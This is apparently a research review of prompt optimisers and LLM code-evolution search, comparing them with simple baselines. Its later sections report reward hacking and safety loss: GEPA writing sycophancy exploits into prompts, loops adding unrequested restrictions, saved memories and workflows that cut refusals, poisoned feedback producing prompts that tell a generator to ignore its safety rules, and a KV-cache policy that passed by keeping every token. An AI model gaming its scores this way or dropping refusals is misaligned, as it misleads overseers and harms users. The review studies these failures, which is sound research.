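| Task | Start | Generate-and-select | GEPA | Rollouts, generate-and-select | Rollouts, GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 59.0 | 65.0 | 1,020 | 6,871 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 620 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 320 | 1,839 |
| IFBench | 48.1 | 51.5 | 49.8 | 620 | 3,593 |
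| PUPA | 80.8 | 94.1 | 90.1 | 920 | 2,426 |
| HoVer | 40.3 | 54.7 | 49.7 | 7,068 | 7,051 |
| Average | 50.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 1,761 | 3,936 |

The averages were equal, and generate-and-select used 55% fewer rollouts and cost 32% less. With Qwen3 8B, generate-and-select averaged 62.1% and GEPA averaged 62.5%.

The exact tie depends on Chen's decision to raise the rollout budget for HoVer. Chen first gave generate-and-select 620 rollouts on that task, where it scored only 45.7%, and then raised the budget to match GEPA's. With the first HoVer result, generate-and-select would average 59.6%, using about a sixth of GEPA's rollouts. Each figure comes from a single run, and where several runs existed, Chen reported the one with the best validation score. The stated budgets seem to leave out the rollouts from the other runs. The experiment therefore shows that a much simpler method gets most of the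 gain, but not that the two methods are equally good.

GEPA's evaluator lists the missing articles on HotpotQA and HoVer, but GEPA doesn't consistently beat generate-and-select, which won by five points on HoVer with almost the same budget. On HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 Mini, raising generate-and-select's budget to 6,120 rollouts cut GEPA's lead from 6.0 to 1.3 points. With Qwen3 8B, the extra rollouts didn't help, and GEPA stayed three points ahead.

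Chen also ran a cleaner test on StablePrompt, an optimiser that uses reinforcement learning to train the writing model as the loop runs. Freezing the writing model's weights removes that training and changes little else. With a small Gemma model, the frozen version did about as well on two groups of classification tasks, at roughly a third of the cost. Training added 1.8 points on a broad knowledge test, 2.3 points on a set of open-ended tasks, and 4.4 points on inferring instructions from examples. The frozen version closed the 4.4-point gap when it ran for 100 passes through the data instead of 30, but Chen didn't run the trained version for longer too, so it might have moved ahead again.

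### Overfitting to the validation set

In Chen's experiments, the validation scores were often much higher than the test scores. On IFBench with GPT-4.1 Mini, the chosen prompt scored 96.7% on the validation examples and 51.5% on the test set. Choosing the prompt with the highest validation score favors prompts that scored well by luck (the winner's curse), but this can explain less than half of the 45-point gap. The budget of 620 rollouts is enough to test 20 prompts on 30 examples each. If every prompt had a true accuracy of 51.5%, the best of 20 would score about 17 points too high by luck, and less if the prompts' errors overlapped. The rest of the gap must have another cause, perhaps easier validation examples.

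The choice of validation examples also affected which prompt won. On AIME-2025 with Qwen3 8B, Chen compared three validation sets from the same pool of 45 problems:

| Validation set | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| First 15 problems | 73.3 | 46.0 |
| Random 15 problems | 66.7 | 55.3 |
| All 45 problems | 55.6 | 53.3 |

The full set gave the most accurate estimate, although the random 15 led to a slightly better prompt. The two-point difference means little on so few problems, but the first 15 seem to have represented the rest poorly.

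More search made the overfitting worse on LiveBench-Math. When Chen raised the budget from 620 to 1,860 rollouts, the validation score rose and the test score fell with both models. Melcer and colleagues found no such pattern when they reused the same 30 training questions for ten passes. Accuracy on those questions changed little after the first pass, and the loops also failed to learn deliberately wrong answers over the ten passes. The two findings are compatible because Chen's loop selected prompts by validation score, which favours lucky ones, whereas Melcer and colleagues tested whether repeated criticism makes a prompt fit its training examples increasingly closely.

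### A faulty starting prompt

Feedback helps only if the writing model can work out what went wrong. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on school maths problems from GSM8K, starting from an official GEPA prompt with a faulty output format. The prompt asks for the final answer before the working, so the generator commits to an answer before doing any reasoning. With Qwen3-4B as the generator, the score fell from 23.81% with the starting prompt to 13.50% after GEPA had run.

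The writing model received the failed answers, which showed the two fields in the wrong order, but it never identified the order as the problem. Instead, it repeatedly attributed the errors to the generator's reasoning and added advice such as checking each calculation. Using GPT-4o mini as the writing model instead of Qwen3-8B gave 23.43%, so GEPA didn't lower the score, but it still didn't fix the field order. After a person swapped the two fields, the prompt scored 85.59% without any search, and GEPA then raised the score to 86.53%.

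Liu and colleagues built an alternative, VISTA, which separates diagnosing a fault from rewriting the prompt. One model suggests several possible causes, mostly from a list that people wrote in advance, and another rewrites the prompt once for each cause. The loop then compares the rewrites by testing them. Starting from the faulty prompt, VISTA reached 87.57% on GSM8K, but only 22.97% without the list, so the gain depends on human knowledge of common faults. The list covers structural faults like this one, which makes GSM8K with this prompt a favourable test for VISTA. On AIME-2025, where the format matters less, VISTA led GEPA by between two and seven points.

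GEPA also barely improved on a one-sentence starting prompt, going from 20.67% to 21.68% while VISTA reached 85.67%, so a bad format was not the only obstacle. These results show that a loop with full access to its failures can still miss a simple cause, but they involve small models on one dataset, so they don't show how often this happens with GEPA.

### New topics for a research agent

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA with newer models on a harder problem. The agent searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. A coordinating model follows one prompt for planning and writing, and a research model follows another for searching. A report scores zero if its answer is wrong. Otherwise, the score depends on whether the links work, whether the sources are relevant and support the claims, and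 whether the citations are numbered properly. GPT-5.4 ran the agent and GPT-5.5 wrote the new prompts.

The training and validation sets had 24 questions each, and the test set had 500. No topic appeared in more than one set, so memorised facts could not help on the test. The average test score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107). The new prompts scored higher on 287 questions and lower on 147. Two further runs of the optimiser gained 0.130 and 0.112, so the improvement was not limited to one run.

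The validation gain in the main run was much larger, at 0.202. Nothing suggests that memorised text raised the scores, although nearly half of the winning prompts' text consisted of training questions with their answers and sources. On those 24 training questions, the new prompts gained only 0.090, about the same as on new topics. On fresh questions about the training topics, they gained less where the prompt contained memorised answers (0.071) than where it didn't (0.154). Some of these groups are small, and Lumer and colleagues ran each question only once per prompt. They attribute the inflated validation gain to selection on a small set with a noisy judge.

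Lumer and colleagues then varied the feedback and kept the rest of the loop the same. In the normal version, the writing model received separate results for links, relevance and factual support, while in a reduced version it received only the overall score. The normal version gained an average of 0.075 on 120 new questions, and the reduced version lost 0.021. Averaging three rounds of scoring didn't increase the gain. They call the separate results "the causal ingredient" behind the improvement, which is a strong claim for an experiment with two runs per version. The reduced version found no improvement in one of its runs.

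Much of what the loop found was simple advice: put the answer first, give each claim its own citation, check that the page supports the claim, and cite only pages from the collection. When Lumer and colleagues removed the memorised text, the prompt kept about 57% of the gain on 100 test questions, though a difference of that size could be chance. They describe this version as a hand-written recipe that a practitioner could have produced without a search. However, they made it by deleting parts of the optimised prompt, so it doesn't show that anyone would have thought of those rules beforehand.

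The same judges scored the test set, so Lumer and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, a model from a different company, rescore 12 test questions. The gain was 0.129 by Claude's scores and 0.069 by the original judges' scores, which is reassuring, though 12 questions are very few.

### Independent sampling in code search

An equally simple control for code search is *independent sampling*, which asks a model for many programs, each from the task description alone, and keeps the one with the best score. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared it with ShinkaEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve. They also tried *sequential sampling*, which generates a batch of programs, puts a random selection of those that ran into the next prompt, and repeats. It uses the scores only at the end, to pick the best program.

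On nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with a budget of $20 per method on each problem, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four and sequential sampling did so on six. The comparison is rough because ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, but its first author helped with those runs, so poor configuration probably doesn't explain its results. Sequential sampling matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems. On another, which asks how many spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, sequential sampling reached 438 and AlphaEvolve reached 593. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and was probably much larger.

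Results were similar on ten practical optimisation problems with 50 programs per method, where both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling beat a specialised system called AIDE on six, but independent sampling beat it on only two. Earlier programs and textual feedback helped in the competitions, though choosing parents by score was not necessary.

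Human input, such as hints and the problem statement, often mattered more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square includes hints from the mathematical literature. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them. On a problem called the uncertainty inequality, where lower is better, every method improved the previous bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. When one system in a comparison has better hints or a better problem statement, its advantage may therefore come from that human work rather than from its search method.

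### Counting tokens instead of programs

Studies of code search usually give each method the same number of programs. This favours methods with long prompts, because a prompt that contains several earlier programs uses more tokens than a bare task description. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference in 600 runs of OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve on five tasks with GPT-5 mini. One program from an evolutionary search used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000, so the same token budget allows about six times as many independent samples.

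With equal numbers of tokens, evolutionary search beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 pairs of system and task, and sampling was slightly ahead in one. Evolutionary search led by 23 to 28% in the other three pairs, which all involved the Heilbronn problem of placing points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

Comparing at equal tokens instead of equal programs lowered evolutionary search's average advantage over independent sampling only from 9% to 7%. Accounting therefore explains less of the published advantage than Oved and colleagues suggest when they call it "often an accounting artifact". Equal tokens give independent sampling more samples, but these don't help much because it has nearly stopped improving by then. On three of the five tasks, the last doubling of samples raised the best score by less than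 half a percent. Excluding invalid programs made a larger difference on one task, where it reduced an apparent fivefold advantage to 2%.

A small percentage lead can also matter. On circle packing, two of the systems led by 4%, or about 0.1 on a score of 2.6, while records for that problem differ by about 0.001. The comparison's budget ran out while evolutionary search was still improving, so longer runs might widen its lead.

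The Heilbronn result fits what Gideoni and colleagues found on the same problem with other models. Independent sampling reached 0.0334, ShinkaEvolve 0.0356, and sequential sampling 0.0365, the same as AlphaEvolve. Building on earlier programs helps on this problem, but choosing them by score may not be necessary. The second inference is based on single results and needs more runs to confirm it.

### Noisy scores and the choice of agent designs

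In most code search, a program gets the same score each time it is tested, but the score can vary when the program itself calls a language model. Gideoni and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and a system called ADAS to design small agents for AIME competition problems. Each agent was a program that coordinated several calls to GPT-4.1 nano. As a control, the researchers hand-wrote an agent that sent the model each problem five or ten times and returned the most common answer.

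The searches scored each design on the 2024 problems, with three attempts per problem, and the winners were then tested on the 2025 problems. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for every search method and by about five for the majority vote. The 2025 problems were probably harder, which would explain the majority vote's drop. All the automatically chosen designs scored lower there than the majority vote.

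When Gideoni and colleagues scored the chosen designs again with ten attempts per problem, the designs' results on the 2024 problems fell too. The searches had largely selected designs that had scored well by luck. The retest also removed the apparent difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling, and each had about an even chance of beating the other in a given run.

More attempts per design would reduce the noise, but lowering the standard deviation to half a point would take over 60 attempts per problem. Gideoni and colleagues instead gave every design a rough first score and retested only the top 20%, which took about half the resources of retesting everything. With this procedure and a comparison based on individual runs instead of averages, independent sampling found a design about as good as the ten-answer majority vote. Better scoring helped more than either of the more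 complex search methods had.

### Variation between runs

Many papers rank search methods after a single run. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues tested how reliable these rankings are by running each system 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 steps per run. They used the results to calculate the expected best score for any number of runs.

On a task about planning data transfers between cloud services, EvoX came last of the three systems with one run and first with 40, while OpenEvolve fell from second place to last. Part of EvoX's lead may not be real, because the comparison by tokens showed that its top program on this task had supplied its own price data to the simulator. But the order also changed on the Heilbronn problem, where the evaluator checks the output properly. AdaEvolve led with one run and EvoX with 40, both by small margins.

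Some systems produce steady results, while others produce occasional very good ones. A person who can run a system only once should prefer a high average, while a person who can run it 40 times and keep the best result benefits from more variation. Ranking systems by average result and ranking them by best result are both valid, but a paper that reports only one ranking is a poor guide for readers planning a different number of runs.

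Results from prompt optimisers also vary between runs. In the three runs by Lumer and colleagues, the test gain ranged from 0.079 to 0.130, and the validation gain exceeded it by between 0.034 and 0.160, so the gap from one run could not have been used to correct the validation score in another.

### What changes inside the programs

A final score doesn't show whether a search found a new method or adjusted an old one. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve on 16 mathematical and competitive programming tasks. A language model labeled each edit with one or more of nine types, and its labels agreed well with a person's on a sample of 200.

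The most common edits changed numerical settings. Edits that added an outside software library, made the program faster or changed its overall structure were more likely to raise the score. This correlation doesn't prove that making more such edits would improve a search. The library label was also the only one on which the model and the person agreed poorly.

Most of the steps in a run did not lead to the winning program. Each run had 100 steps, but the typical winning program was only six edits away from the starting program on the mathematical tasks and four on the programming tasks. About 30% of the lines that the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

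Pelleriti and colleagues also rescored 30 programming runs on the private tests that the competition uses for its final ranking. Two of the four systems overfitted to the public tests on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's improvements raised its private rating by 1,606 points, while ShinkaEvolve's private rating fell by 1,610 even though its public score rose.

### Where elaborate feedback earns its cost

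The evidence for detailed feedback is most consistent on LiveBench-Math. GEPA beat the generate-and-select control there by about five points with both of Chen's models, and giving the control more rollouts lowered its test score. LiveBench-Math is also the dataset where showing failures helped in Zhou and Cheng's experiment, so a lucky run is a less likely explanation.

If the evaluator already scores each fault separately, as it did for the research agent, those scores are also worth passing to the writing model. There is little evidence that they help, but they add only a few lines to the model's input and need no extra rollouts. A list of common faults is similarly easy to add, and it can lead the writing model to causes it would not suggest by itself.

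On classification, formatting and short instruction-following tasks, generate-and-select usually does about as well for less money. In code search, a batch of independent samples is an inexpensive way to test whether a more complex system is worth trying. If the best score stops rising early and stays well below known results, as it did on the Heilbronn problem, building on earlier programs is likely to help. If the best score comes close to the best known result, a long evolutionary run is hard to justify unless tiny improvements are valuable.

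Elaborate feedback can also make the final prompt more expensive to use. In Chen's experiment, GEPA's prompts for HotpotQA came to 2,105 tokens, compared with 591 for generate-and-select, and the generator has to process those tokens for every question. The research agent's new prompts increased its token use by about 32% per question, mainly because the agent read more material before answering. For a prompt that will handle millions of requests, the extra tokens can soon cost more than the search did.

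## Experiments on reward hacking and loss of safety

Comparing two optimisers can't reveal reward hacking if the same faulty evaluator scores both. Detecting it requires a second measure that the loop does not optimise, such as human ratings or the share of harmful requests that the generator refuses. If the score rises while the second measure stays flat or falls, either the score has stopped tracking quality or the loop has damaged something the score doesn't measure.

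Researchers usually plant a fault in the evaluator or choose a task where they expect one. Their experiments can show that a fault is enough to mislead a loop, and often how it does so, but not how common such faults are in practice. The second measure used to check the evaluator's scores may also be wrong, especially when it is another LLM judge.

### Early evidence from essays and tweets

Two papers from 2024 gave early evidence that feedback can make a model's output worse without any training. Both studied self-refinement within a single conversation, not prompts saved for later use. The models they tested are long out of date, so the papers are mainly of historical interest.

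In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 edit 23 college application essays. One copy of the model rated each essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested improvements. Another copy rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times. Between them, three people with a background in the humanities then rated every version against the same rubric. No one rated two versions of the same essay.

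The judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar ratings. After editing, the judge's ratings rose well above the human ones, and in the last round the human ratings fell while the judge's stayed high. Grammar and punctuation were the only part of the rubric where both sets of ratings kept rising. With GPT-4 in both roles, the gap was smaller, and the human ratings rose again in the later rounds.

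Pan and colleagues suggest that the two copies misread the rubric in the same way because they are the same model. That can't fully explain the gap between the model's ratings and the human ones, because the model's ratings stayed close to the human ones when it rated each essay without the earlier conversation. The gap also depended on what both copies had seen. It grew when both saw the last three rounds instead of only one, and it was no longer statistically significant when one copy saw three rounds and the other saw one.

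Evaluators in prompt loops usually grade outputs without a shared history, so this fault may matter less there. But the judge that rated essays in isolation had no influence on the editing, so its agreement with people doesn't show that it would have stayed accurate if the edits had been aimed at raising its ratings.

The other paper, *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, concerns side effects. Pan and colleagues describe a test with simulated humans in which a model revised tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets also became more toxic. An evaluator can measure engagement accurately and still miss this, because toxicity isn't part of the score.

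### Prompts that demand more than the task does

In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) looked for something similar in saved prompts. PrefPO is an optimiser from their company, Distyl AI. In each round, a language model compares the outputs of two prompts without seeing the prompts, picks the better one and explains why. The optimiser then uses that explanation to rewrite the losing prompt and adds the result to the pool of prompts.

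One experiment compared two methods of improving prompts, PrefPO and TextGrad, on 148 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. GPT-4o, the generator, had failed each of these prompts at least once in 20 attempts. GPT-5 rewrote the prompts, and each method had 15 rounds per prompt. A separate judge, GPT-4.1, then decided by a majority of three votes whether each rewritten prompt "hacked" its criteria by adding restrictions beyond them to make a pass more likely.

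| Prompts | Flagged as hacking | Passed all 20 attempts | Average length, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.8% | – | 1 |
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 84.5% | 14.7 times |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 82.4% | 4.7 times |
| PrefPO, with an instruction to make minimal changes | 31% | 75.7% | 2.2 times |

One original prompt is for a newspaper ad template for a dog cage, with fewer than 200 words and three to five uses of "unfortunately". Singhal and colleagues gave the judge a rewritten version of this prompt as an example of hacking. The rewritten prompt limits the ad to 150 words, requires "unfortunately" exactly three times, bans it from the start of a sentence, and requires a comma or full stop right after it. An ad could pass every check without obeying any of these extra rules. In another case, TextGrad changed a request for at least 50 sentences into one for exactly 65.

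Whether this counts as reward hacking is debatable. The loop whose judge favoured certain keywords raised its score without finding more defects, whereas a 150-word ad with three uses of "unfortunately" is what the user asked for. A careful human writer might also aim for 150 words when the limit is 200. But the generator has less freedom, which may make its writing stilted. Singhal and colleagues say that such restrictions make the responses worse, but they measured pass rates and prompt quality, not response quality.

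The flags are also uncertain. Nobody checked them by hand, and although the judge's three votes agreed on 83% of TextGrad's prompts and 91% of PrefPO's, this only shows that GPT-4.1 is consistent. It also flagged about one in eight of the original prompts, which no optimiser had touched. One was a request for startup ideas for developing regions, with an instruction to respond in English. The judge's instructions also draw fine distinctions. They allow a prompt to suggest 950 to 1,100 words when the minimum is 900, as long as it also states the real minimum, but they count it as hacking if a prompt says that a required closing phrase may not appear earlier in the text.

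Length probably explains part of the difference between the two methods. The judge had to check every line and fail the prompt if any line added a restriction, so a longer prompt had more chances to fail. TextGrad's prompts were about three times as long as PrefPO's. If every stretch of text had the same independent chance of a flag, tripling the length would by itself raise PrefPO's rate from 37% to about 75%. TextGrad's text may therefore not be much worse line for line, though the flags can still be correct, since adding restrictions is one way a prompt gets longer.

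Singhal and colleagues were also testing their own method, PrefPO, against TextGrad. They suggest that PrefPO does better because comparing two outputs is easier than judging one, and because it rewrites only the losing prompt. They didn't test these explanations separately, and PrefPO's optimiser was also instructed to keep the core task unchanged. Still, the rates for both methods are far above the 12.8% for the original prompts. It seems safe to conclude that these loops often add rules nobody asked for, and that TextGrad adds more than PrefPO.

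### Whether an exploit shows in the prompt

The extra rules in the dog-cage prompt are easy to spot. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, tested whether more harmful exploits are too. They ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately faulty scores and checked whether the resulting prompts described the fault.

In one task, simulated users wrote about mistaken or speculative ideas, such as a suspicion that their tiles were tracking them. A record of earlier conversations showed whether each user tended to follow AI advice uncritically or to check it. The score rewarded *sycophancy*, agreeing with users to please them, only towards users who tended to follow advice uncritically.

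GEPA found this exploit and wrote it explicitly into the prompt, which instructed the generator to use the record to sort users into sceptics and believers. For a sceptic, the generator was to treat the suspicion as a delusion, a stress reaction or an error. For a believer, the prompt read, "The user's suspicion is objectively true and supported by hidden knowledge". Anyone who read this prompt before release would have reason to block it.

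The other two tasks gave similar results. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint towards a wrong answer, and the score rewarded following the hint. In the other, the generator built chains of linked words and had to criticise its own work. An LLM judge read both, so admitting a weakness could lower the score. In all three tasks, most of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hacking. Models that had learned the same exploits through reinforcement learning mentioned them less consistently in their written reasoning. Biddulph and Carroll had chosen tasks where a model can exploit the score without reasoning about it first, so the comparison favours prompts.

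The researchers then had a language model delete the instructions that described the exploit. The faulty score generally fell, the true quality rose, and hacking became less frequent. The shortened sycophancy prompt no longer included the instruction to sort users by how trusting they were, but it kept the loop's advice to cite the lack of scientific evidence and to suggest therapy.

Deleting the words fixes the prompt but not the evaluator, so a loop restarted with the same score could find the same exploit. Biddulph and Carroll also suggest using the prompt to locate the fault. For example, if the prompt contains an instruction to follow hints, people can remove the hints from the data, and if it contains an instruction for the generator to praise its own word chains, they can hide the self-criticism from the judge.

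Reading the prompt has several weaknesses as a check, and some appeared in these experiments. The model that deleted the exploit sometimes left wording that still encouraged it. One such prompt called the generator "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". The phrase contains no instruction to cheat, but when the hint was a fake grading script, it made the generator copy the script's answer more often. In the sycophancy task, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the generator confirm users' beliefs. After the deletions, hacking was less common but didn't stop.

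A prompt also may not mention an exploit that the generator already uses without instructions. In an early version of the word-chain task, the generator often left out the self-criticism before any optimisation, so GEPA did not need to add an instruction to do so. Biddulph and Carroll changed the task to make the generator criticise its work by default, but in real use nobody would know to make that change.

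They also knew which exploit to look for, because they had built it. Someone checking an unfamiliar prompt would have to notice the exploit and recognise it as a fault. Even clear wording can have surprising effects. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score and produced a prompt that contained trivia. A reviewer would probably find the trivia odd, but wouldn't guess that it made most of the answers wrong.

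Some optimisers write prompts that aren't readable. Singhal and colleagues mention RLPrompt, a 2022 method based on reinforcement learning, whose prompts are ungrammatical but effective. Biddulph and Carroll never got an entirely unreadable prompt from GEPA and don't expect one unless someone trains the writing model to produce it. In two of their three tasks, however, no prompt scored as high as reinforcement learning, possibly because some strategies are hard to put into words. A prompt that openly describes an exploit is good evidence that the evaluator is faulty, but a harmless-looking prompt is much weaker evidence that it is sound.

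### Saved experience that weakens refusals

In the sycophancy task, the score rewarded the harmful behaviour directly. A loop can also make a system less safe when its score is unrelated to safety. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that change themselves as they work. Some retrained their own weights. Others kept their weights fixed and saved notes on past tasks, tools they had written, or a new *workflow*, the sequence of model calls that handles a task. The second group closely resembles prompt loops, because the model stays the same and the saved material changes what it receives or how the system uses its answers.

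In the first memory experiment, Shao and colleagues had an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on bugs from SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and save the strategies it drew from them. In the workflow experiment, they ran the optimiser AFlow for 20 rounds to improve how a system based on Qwen2.5-72B solved programming problems. They then tested both systems on RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for harmful code. In a second memory experiment, they gave seven models a record of past cases with user ratings and tested them on new cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. They also tried adding a short safety instruction in each experiment.

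| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved coding strategies | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Saved coding strategies | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Rated past cases | Unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Optimised workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Optimised workflow | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

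The saved coding strategies made the agent refuse far less often, even though they came from ordinary bug fixing. With the strategies in memory, about a quarter of requests ended in neither a refusal nor a successful attack, so not every lost refusal led to harm. The before-and-after comparison can't show whether the advice in the strategies mattered or whether any long text about coding would have had the same effect. The safety instruction, which told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals.

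The workflow result has a simpler explanation. The optimised workflow ran three independent attempts at each task and then had a model combine or choose among them. Shao and colleagues found that this last step tended to pick the more detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the more dangerous one. If each attempt refused 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, all three would refuse only 0.363³, or 4.8%, of the time. A final step that always picks an answer over a refusal could therefore explain the whole drop in the refusal rate to 5.6%. Attempts at the same request probably aren't independent, so other changes in the workflow may have contributed. Making three attempts and keeping the best is a sensible way to write code, and someone reading the workflow probably wouldn't see it as a safety risk.

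The experiment with rated cases is closer to reward hacking. In one medical case, the record suggested that reassurance had earned good ratings, and the agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Shao and colleagues wrote these records by hand, so the 71.8% measures how readily models follow a misleading record, not how often an agent would create one itself.

They also ran a simulation in which a customer-service agent built up its own record over 100 rounds. Its behaviour on ten test requests stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. Shortly before that, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. A check at round 50 would have missed the problem. This was one simulation with ten test requests, so it shows that a sudden change is possible but gives little indication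 of when to expect one.

In the tool experiments in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, agents wrote a tool for one task and later reused it in a task where security mattered. The reuse was unsafe in 65.5% of cases on average across eight models. The paper's introduction gives over 76%, but in the detailed results 76% is the rate for the worst model, GPT-4o. About half of the failures came from a flaw in the tool and half from a missing check when the agent used it. The experiments have no "before" figure, and the same models might write equally unsafe code without saving any tools, so the results don't show that reuse made things worse.

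Agents were also poor at spotting harmful code in external tools. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.3% of the time. When instructed to check for safety first, it refused 69.0% of the time, so it was able to spot much of the malicious code.

### Poisoned queries and feedback

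A loop that learns from customers' messages or an outside scoring service also takes in whatever an attacker puts there. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested how much damage this could do. The researchers ran TextGrad for 50 steps with GPT-4.1 as both generator and optimiser, starting from the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". After optimisation steps, they measured the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, on 300 requests that the loop had not used.

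| What the attacker could influence | Score used by the loop | Rate at the start | Highest rate at any later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Helpfulness | 7% | 5% |
| Queries | Correctness | 8% | 27% |
| Queries, with false ratings inside them | Helpfulness | 7% | 30% |
| Queries, with false ratings inside them | Correctness | 8% | 56% |
| The score itself | Harmfulness in place of helpfulness | 7% | 54% |

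Feeding the loop harmful requests did not make it less safe when the score measured helpfulness. After the first batch, the optimiser wrote instructions to refuse such requests, and even the worst later prompt was slightly safer than the original. Zhao and colleagues think this helpfulness score also favours harmless answers. When they used a correctness score instead, the attack success rate rose to 27%, although no one had tampered with the scoring. A team that chooses a score for its accuracy may lose some protection without noticing. However, every training request in that test was harmful, so a loop running on ordinary customer messages would probably change much less.

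Manipulated feedback did more damage. When the score secretly measured harmfulness, the prompts moved towards harm even though the optimiser's instructions were still to make the generator more helpful. A second optimiser, Trace, gave nearly the same result. GPT-5.1's attack success rate rose from 1% to 24%, so a more capable model was safer but still vulnerable. Placing false ratings inside the queries also worked, and requires no access to the evaluator. When about 90% of the queries came from a mostly harmless collection, the attack success rate still rose from 8% to 18%.

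These results seem to conflict with those of Melcer and colleagues, who gave a similar loop wrong answers and found no significant loss of accuracy. The difference may depend on whether the false feedback follows a consistent pattern. Wrong answers to science questions follow no rule that an optimiser could write down, whereas ratings that favour harmful answers consistently reward a short instruction to stop refusing.

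When the score was manipulated, one of the worst prompts told the generator to ignore its internal safety rules, which any reviewer would catch. When the queries contained false ratings, the worst prompts were milder. They asked the generator to fulfil requests thoroughly and keep refusals to a minimum, which could pass for good customer service.

Zhao and colleagues tested one defence, which marks where each user's text begins and ends so that the optimiser doesn't mistake it for real feedback. With this defence, false ratings raised the attack success rate from 7% to 15% instead of 30%, and the helpfulness score didn't fall. The defence can't help if the attacker controls the score itself. For that case, they suggest using several independent scores and looking for large disagreements between them, but they didn't test this. It would work only if the attacker couldn't control all the scores.

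Each figure comes from a single run, and the highest rate over 50 steps overstates the danger for a loop that stops at another step. Neither problem plausibly explains a rise from 7% to 54%, but the smaller differences are less certain, including how much of the remaining rise under the defence is due to the attack.

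## Failures recorded in real optimisation runs

In an ordinary run, nobody deliberately plants a fault in the evaluator, and the people in charge discover one only when a score looks wrong, if at all. Published accounts of such runs show that failures can occur and how they happened, but not how often, because unnoticed failures go unreported and few people write up runs in which nothing went wrong.

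The accounts also over-represent failures that make good stories. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour by machine-learning systems, from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new first-hand accounts, and the rest come from papers and interviews. The collection leaves out systems that behaved as expected. Wahi likewise warns that the failures in the field report turned up during other work, so their relative numbers are not meaningful.

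### KV-cache policies that kept every token

When a language model reads a long text, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) so it doesn't have to recompute them while writing its answer. This store, the *KV cache*, can take up more memory than the model itself. An *eviction policy* saves memory by choosing which tokens to keep. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used OpenEvolve to search for better policies. Each candidate was a short program that scored the tokens and returned a list of those to keep.

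Each candidate policy chose which tokens to keep and had a budget for how many it could keep. The evaluator applied the policy's choice and ran a language model on part of RULER, a set of 13 tasks that test how well a model finds and uses information in long texts. It checked the model's answers but not how many tokens the policy had kept, and no other code outside the candidate enforced the budget.

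Poudel and colleagues ran four searches of 500 iterations each from a weak starting program. In a full test that required policies to discard 88% of the tokens, two of the winning policies scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for the model with nothing discarded. The difference looked suspiciously small, so the researchers inspected the tokens and found that both policies had kept all of them.

The cause was a few missing characters. Suppose a policy may keep two of five tokens and scores them 0.1, 0.7, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3. The original code rearranges the list so that the two best tokens, the second and the fourth, come last, then cuts off everything before them. The generator had deleted the cut, so the list still held all five tokens and the model answered as well as before. The deletion may have been an ordinary programming mistake rather than an attempt to cheat, but the evaluator ranked this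 candidate first.

With the cut restored, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, both below the 70.6 reached by the best existing policy in the same test. The researchers' own best policy, from another run that began with a much better program, scored 84.6.

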